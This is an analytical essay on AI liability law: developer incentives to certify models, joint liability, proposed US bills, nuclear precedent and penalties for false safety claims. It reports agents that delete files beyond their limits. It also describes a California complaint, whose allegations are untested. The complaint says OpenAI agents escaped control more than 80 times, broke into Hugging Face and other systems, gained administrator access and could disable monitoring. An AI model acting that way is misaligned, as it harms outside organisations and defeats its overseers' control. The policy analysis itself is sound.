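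An auditor who doubts that a company will survive can issue a "going-concern" warning. In the Journal of Accountancy in 2001, Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan reported that companies that later went bankrupt had received such warnings less often after the act. This is the result we would expect from the certification example, since auditors issued fewer warnings when they expected to pay less for a missed one.

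The comparison has weaknesses. It covers only bankrupt companies, so it shows missed warnings but not false alarms, which also become rarer when auditors warn less often. The act also wrote the duty to report such doubts into statute, among other changes, so the change in how damages were shared may not have been responsible. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found that shareholders had sued auditors less often since the act and that courts dismissed more of the lawsuits. Better auditing alone could not explain the decline. Auditors also examine somebody else's accounts, whereas A certifies its own product and may be more tempted to overlook a problem.

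Evidence on accidents seems at first to point the other way. Daniel Carvell, Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod found in 2012 that accidental deaths fell in American states that cut back joint and several liability. This may have been because claimants could no longer collect everything from the richest defendant and had to pursue the smaller ones too, some of which could have prevented the accident. Reducing A's share in this way would put more pressure on B and C, so safety could improve overall even if A took less care.

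Research on hospitals suggests that reforms that move the cost of liability have different effects from reforms that reduce it. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises a study by Iizuka of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007. Preventable complications fell in states that had reformed joint and several liability, but rose in states that had capped punitive damages and in states that had let courts hear that a victim had already received compensation from another source. An indemnity between A and B resembles the first kind of reform if B can pay, but the second if B can't, because only the victims then bear the cost.

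None of these accident studies measured whether anyone's judgment of risk had become more accurate. States also often changed several rules at once, and states that reform their tort law may differ from other states in ways that affect accidents.

Medical implants show what can happen when liability falls heavily on a supplier that gains little from a product. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of them failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily defending them, and it and other suppliers stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Congress gave suppliers special protection in 1998.

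*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared innovation in implants with innovation in technologies that the lawsuits did not affect. The suppliers' increased liability risk greatly reduced new implant technology but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting in polymers. The suppliers could abandon implants with little financial loss because implants were a tiny part of their business.

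An AI developer could do the same with a small but valuable use of its model. Suppose certifying the model for one kind of hospital work would earn the developer $1 million and benefit society by $50 million, but could cause a $1 billion loss. Society should accept up to a 5% chance of that loss, but a fully liable developer would accept at most 0.1%. Instead of testing the model for hospitals, the developer would probably forbid them to use it. That would protect the developer from lawsuits, but hospitals would learn nothing about how well the model works, and some might use it anyway.

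Liability for a company's own products can have a better effect. In a later study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) found that litigation appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. The likelihood of litigation depended substantially on how much information about adverse events was public. This pressure is probably weak in the AI industry, because outsiders can learn of few incidents from companies' own reports.

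### Prices, reputation and regulators

Customers could discipline A without going to court, by paying less for its model. Suppose B pays the remaining 40% of any loss that someone traces to the two companies. If the risk is 15%, B expects to pay 0.5 × 0.4 × 150 million, or 30 million dollars, so a well-informed B would pay A 30 million less for the certified model. A's gain would fall to 20 million dollars, less than the 45 million it expects to pay in damages, and A would not certify. With this price adjustment, A's limit falls from 16.7% to 10% and the test is worth 12.5 million dollars. How the companies divide the loss no longer affects either figure. The limit stays above 5% because the price doesn't reflect harms that nobody traces to either company.

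This works only if B knows the risk. If B learns of it mainly from A's own certification, the price depends on what A claims. A customer that deals with A for years may learn whether to trust A's claims, but a rare failure might not occur in that time.

Customers also have less reason to demand protection for other people. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* notes that users who fear uncompensated harm may avoid a product, which pushes companies to make it safer and easier to check. It adds that third parties may be unable to apply this pressure. In the insurance case, the garages and clinics did not choose the agent and could not have refused it.

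A loss of reputation can have a similar effect to legal damages. Suppose the public would connect a serious harm with A half the time, and the lost business would then cost A 200 million dollars. Under weakened liability, A's limit falls from 16.7% to 12.5%, and the test becomes worth 5 million dollars. The lost business would have to cost 1.4 billion dollars to bring the limit down to 5%.

Reputation has two advantages over liability. Journalists and customers may blame A on evidence that would fail in court, although they may also blame the wrong company. Companies can also lose reputation for being too cautious. The Journal of Accountancy article notes that auditors' standing could suffer if they raised false alarms about bankruptcy. Reputation may also explain some behaviour that liability does not. For example, Anthropic changed its published rating of catastrophic risk from "very low"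 to "low". A company that cared only about lawsuits would have had little reason to word this so plainly, because future claimants could quote the less favourable rating against it.

Regulators have the most direct means of improving accuracy, because they can demand test results and penalise false ones before anyone is harmed. They don't need to show which company caused a loss, so a long supply chain doesn't weaken this incentive the way it weakens liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they warn that companies will probably know much more than the officials who supervise them, and that industry may gain too much influence over a regulator.

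The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty can help regulators get the information they need to enforce the Act, but says its scope is legally uncertain. A developer that doubts whether an event counts as a serious incident can read the duty narrowly. A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and weaker liability gives it less reason to look for incidents.

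## Which rules would restore the incentive?

In the certification example, A expected to pay only 30 cents for each dollar of harm, because victims had a 50% chance of tracing a harm to A, and A then owed only 60% of the loss. A legislature could make A owe the whole loss, define which conduct makes each company liable, require records that make harms easier to trace, or penalise unfounded safety claims whether or not harm follows. American lawmakers, campaigners and prosecutors pursued all four approaches in 2026.

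### Making the developer owe the whole loss

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that American states could adopt. It would treat building the most powerful AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophes the models cause. A catastrophe means any of these:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
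- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of more than 1 billion dollars within 12 months

Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that such proof is an impossible burden when the relevant choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". If several large developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Smaller fine-tuners and ordinary deployers would be exempt from the new liability but could still be sued for negligence. A developer could not enforce a contract requiring them to cover its liability, or defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

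None of this would help the outsiders in the insurance case. Their 10 million dollar loss is a hundredth of the property threshold, and much of it may not be property damage. On the earlier assumptions, A trained its model with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the bill's 10²⁶ minimum. The institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and make liability joint and several along the supply chain. That bill might work better for smaller losses, but a developer could escape liability if someone else had substantially altered the model.

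The thresholds also make A's liability jump. Suppose A's model is large enough for the first bill to cover it, and victims still trace a harm to A only half the time. If the possible loss is $1.1 billion in property damage, A would expect to pay 50 cents per dollar of harm and would certify only at risks below 9.1%. If the loss is $900 million, the bill doesn't change A's liability, and A would certify at risks up to 18.5%.

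Strict liability would help keep A's judgment accurate by giving A less reason to avoid testing. If victims don't have to prove carelessness, a record of a bad test result does A much less damage, though it could still persuade a jury to award punitive damages. The model bill gives up some of this advantage for open weights. A developer that publishes weights would be liable for five years for catastrophes involving any version of the model, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" ones, so its test records would matter again.

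The Institute for Law & AI defends strict liability by arguing that companies do too much of an activity when other people bear its risks. But A receives only part of the benefit its model creates, so it might abandon uses that are worth the risk, as suppliers of implant materials did. A could also end up paying for a catastrophe caused mainly by C's recklessness, because the bill lets A recover money only from other large developers.

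No liability rule can make a developer pay money it doesn't have. Lawfare notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage and that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could be worse.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear liability law is the best-known example of naming one payer in advance for an accident with many contributors. Under the international conventions that many countries follow, victims can sue only the plant's operator, and they don't have to prove fault. The United States gets nearly the same result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the operator's insurance to cover anyone who might be liable, including the companies that built the reactor. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available. The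 companies aren't liable beyond that, and Congress would decide on any further compensation.

This supports the model bill less than it first appears to. The nuclear operator corresponds to C, and the reactor's manufacturer, which these rules protect, corresponds to A. American manufacturers had refused to risk their companies on reactors without such protection. In 2010 India adopted a rule closer to the model bill, letting operators recover damages from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor makers largely stayed away. But a nuclear operator understands its plant far better than C understands A's model, so copying the nuclear rule exactly would put the cost on C, which could do little about bad training.

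The shared pool may be the more useful part of the precedent. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would have frontier developers jointly cover the part of a catastrophe's damages that the responsible company could not pay. Suppose developer A is worth 20 billion dollars and causes 100 billion dollars of harm, and four rivals contribute 20 billion each. The victims recover everything. A still loses at most 20 billion, so its incentive doesn't change, but its rivals now have a strong reason to watch it. Nuclear operators watch one another through an institute they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects its members' plants, and its ratings affect their insurance premiums.

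AI developers would find this harder. They compete much more directly than power station operators do, and inspecting a rival means seeing its most valuable secrets. Careful developers would also pay for harm caused by careless ones, which could drive the careful ones out of the market first.

### Dividing liability by conduct

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new safety rules. The White House wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Eastland expects conflicts over who pays (*Trump's AI liability push opens blame game for models gone rogue*, 2026). AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September. President Trump called them "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for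 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026), but a moral obligation would not give a policyholder grounds to sue.

At a Senate hearing the next day, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already hold AI companies to account. He still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, and warned that hacking laws may fail because prosecutors must prove intent. His assessment seems fair, because existing law covers careless companies in principle but makes it hard to prove whose carelessness caused the harm.

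The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, sets out more fully than any other bill in Congress who would be liable for a modified model. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about their products. They would also be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even without proof of fault. "Design" includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so A could not treat a habit that emerged in training as outside its design. Harm includes financial injury, but only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers could sue. A policyholder could therefore sue under the act, but an incorporated garage probably could not.

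A deployer would become liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it. A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it and it changes the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. Even then, the developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the change. If A sold fine-tuning as a service, it authorised B's training and would stay liable for defects in the model it supplied. B would probably be liable too, because it designed and sold its own claims-handling system. If B had instead removed the safeguards from published weights, A could hardly claim not to have anticipated this, since thousands of such models already exist.

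C would do well under the bill. Keeping no backup is neither modification nor misuse, so the outsiders would need ordinary state law to hold C liable. But a deployer must stand in for a developer that is bankrupt or outside the jurisdiction of American courts. This would narrow the payment gap and give C a reason to check a supplier's finances before buying. However, the bill refers only to "the developer", so it is unclear whether C would replace a bankrupt B when A can still pay. Another clause makes a developer and a deployer that both contributed "jointly and severally liable" for the portion each one caused, which mixes two opposite rules. A court would have to choose between them, and the outsiders could gain or lose millions as a result.

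The bill makes proof a little easier, because a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects usually cause. That inference would help a plaintiff suing a single maker, but it would not show whether the defect came from A's training or B's files.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. If it passed, courts could no longer dismiss a whole category of claims on the ground that developers owe strangers no duty. But the outsiders would still have to show which company had broken its duty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would override some state AI rules while letting states adopt stronger protections, so A might still face different rules in different states.

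The other proposals focus on agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents. Under the plan Hawley described, companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a known risk, so a developer that found a risk in testing and carried on anyway is easier to convict than one that never tested its model. The bill also seems unlikely to cover an agent that deletes files it has permission to delete. It would be more likely to apply if C's agent had broken into a clinic's server to look for a missing invoice.

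Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The garages and clinics are third parties because they have no contract with anyone in the chain. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). In the insurance case, A's liability would depend largely on whether B's version still counted as A's model. If it did, A would have good reason to test how its model behaves after fine-tuning. If it didn't, A could avoid the new liability by selling only to companies that retrain the model.

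None of these five proposals was law in early December 2026. Any that the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### Making evidence before the harm

A law could instead make harms easier to trace. In the insurance case, it could require C to store the agent's logs and copies of the files the agent read where the agent could not delete them. B would have to test the model before and after fine-tuning and keep its training files, and A would have to keep every version it released. An expert could then rerun the incident. If this raised the chance of tracing a harm to A from 50% to 90%, A would expect to pay 54 cents per dollar of harm and would stop certifying at a risk of 9.3% instead of 16.7%.

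Such records are expensive, and they are sensitive because C's logs would contain people's medical claims. A company that chooses what to record can leave out whatever might embarrass it. The rule would have to name the tests and events that companies must record, because they could easily meet a general duty to keep adequate documentation with paperwork that is useless as evidence.

Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single customer can see. If six insurers each lose some files, each may blame its own staff until somebody compares the cases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the loss of a few thousand claims files would not qualify.

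Outside evaluators could correct A's judgment before anyone relied on it. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommended that Congress require evaluators inside AI companies during development and internal use. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning. In the insurance case, an evaluator at A might have noticed that A had barely tested whether its model respected deletion limits, and said so before C relaxed its checks. That warning might have prevented the loss, and with it the need to prove what caused it.

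Two companies have since accepted evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements improve on tests that a company runs and describes by itself, but the company still chooses the evaluators, helps set their scope and can decline to renew the arrangement after a critical report.

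A legal duty could fix part of this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could still pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. But an evaluator may still go easy on a company to win next year's contract, and auditors have the same problem. A regulator could reduce it by assigning evaluators to companies and paying them from an industry levy.

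Illinois lawmakers proposed offering developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for some of the largest harms if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer would explain how it assesses dangers and whether its precautions work. A would then publish more about its judgments but face less liability if they were careless and wrong. If liability for a harm falls to zero, A is better off certifying at any level of risk under the certification formula. The exchange would make more sense if an independent evaluator had to confirm the reports first.

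### Liability for the safety claim

A rule could hold A responsible for announcing, without good evidence, that its model reliably stays within its limits. The legal claim would concern what A knew and said, so B's files and C's missing backup would matter much less.

Warranty law already does part of this. An express warranty is a factual promise about a product, and a seller that breaks one can be liable even if it was careful. But AI companies' contracts usually disclaim such promises, and the outsiders bought nothing from A. The AI LEAD Act would count any "material, positive statement" about an AI system as an express warranty and would not require the victim to have a contract with the developer. The policyholders would still have to show that the model failed to match A's statement and that this caused their loss. A could reply that its statement was about the model before B retrained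 it.

The law of misrepresentation can also protect people who never heard the false statement. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a student there said he had assaulted her. California's Supreme Court let her sue the officials, even though she had never seen the letters, because a misleading reference created a foreseeable risk of physical injury to students. A's certification is much like a reference for its model, so the policyholder who fell ill while waiting for treatment might have a claim. The garages and clinics would not, because this rule covers only physical injury.

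The court also pointed out that a former employer can avoid this liability by declining to give a reference. Developer A could likewise respond by no longer certifying its model and saying nothing specific about deletion limits. Customers would then have less information, so a rule against false statements needs to be paired with a duty to publish test results.

Public authorities can act before anyone is injured. SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier example, A knew of a 15% risk, claimed 1%, and expected a net gain of $5 million from the lie even after paying damages. If officials uncover one such lie in five, the penalty must exceed $25 million to make lying unprofitable.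 Taking away the extra $40 million that the false figure earned would also make it unprofitable, even if officials discovered only one lie in seven.

This works best for statements about evidence. If A claims to have run 1,000 tests without a wrongful deletion, officials can ask for the results, but one accident cannot disprove a forecast of a 1% chance of an accident.

### California's suit against OpenAI

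California is testing this approach in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was therefore "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet tested these allegations.

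The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other organisations' systems, including foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

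Bonta wants a court order that would change how OpenAI works. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also seeks restitution and $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant. Boone adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

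If A had misled Californians about its model, the state could win the unfair-competition claim without establishing whether the deletions came from A's training or B's files, which complicates the insurance case. But the policyholders might receive little. Civil penalties go to the government, and restitution under this law normally returns money that the defendant took from people. A took no money from the garages. The deterrent effect depends on how the court counts violations. At 2,500 dollars each, 10,000 violations would add up to the 25 million dollars that A needed to fear in the example above.

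A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety, and a court can order the defendant to remove it. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The local governments that sued did not have to show whose paint was on which wall, and the companies later settled for $305 million. If courts treat AI the same way, the state could act on a danger that several developers had contributed to.

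Other courts are more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not govern the sale of lawful products. An unsafe experiment that breaks into other companies' servers may fit nuisance law better than an ordinary sale, but it is less clear that A's sale of a badly tested model to B would fit. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT will also test these ideas, because it combines nuisance with claims of fraudulent misrepresentation and strict liability (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

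Boone reports that, in the California suit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures that its internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Developers should publish such findings, but if a court treats them mainly as admissions, other developers will publish less. The court could avoid this by penalising OpenAI only for assurances that contradicted what the company knew, and by giving it credit for problems it reported promptly.

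### What each rule would do to A's judgment

The certification example allows a rough comparison of the rules. A again gains $50 million by certifying, the possible loss is $1 billion, and A doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 15%.

| Change to the law | A's expected payment per dollar of harm | Highest risk A accepts | Value of a test to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 cents | 16.7% | 0 |
| A owes the whole loss | 50 cents | 10% | $12.5m |
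| Better evidence | 54 cents | 9.3% | $15.5m |
| Both | 90 cents | 5.6% | $20.5m |

Better evidence increases testing slightly more here than making A liable for all the damages, and it also gives B and C an incentive. The figures assume that keeping records raises the chance of tracing a harm to 90%, which may be optimistic for a model that mixes three companies' contributions.

The table has no row for rules based on conduct because their effect depends on how clearly they define good conduct. If the AI LEAD Act led courts to require specific tests, A could reduce its exposure to negligence claims by running them, though it would remain strictly liable for defects. If courts kept asking only whether A had acted reasonably, its incentive might barely change.

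A penalty for unfounded claims can be much smaller than the harm and still give A a reason to test. Suppose A expects to pay 6 million dollars if it certifies without testing or against a bad result, and the rest of the law stays as it is. Certifying without testing then earns A 20 million dollars on average instead of 26 million. Testing first earns it 23.5 million on average, because A would certify only after a good result. The test is therefore worth 3.5 million dollars to A, whereas before it was worth nothing.

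Such a penalty still works when the possible harm exceeds everything A owns, because A can pay a fine for a false safety report before any catastrophe happens. Evaluators offer the same advantage. Making A liable for the whole loss adds no incentive if the loss would bankrupt A anyway, unless insurers or other developers share the liability and insist on checking A's work.

Liability is most likely to drive developers away where one company would owe all the damages and earns little. In the hospital example, full liability would make A refuse to certify at almost any level of risk. Making A publish its test results would not change that, and fixed costs for evaluators would burden small developers most. For uses like this, a legislature might do better to cap A's liability, provided an independent evaluator has checked its tests. American nuclear law similarly limits what operators owe, while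 the government stations its own inspectors at their plants.
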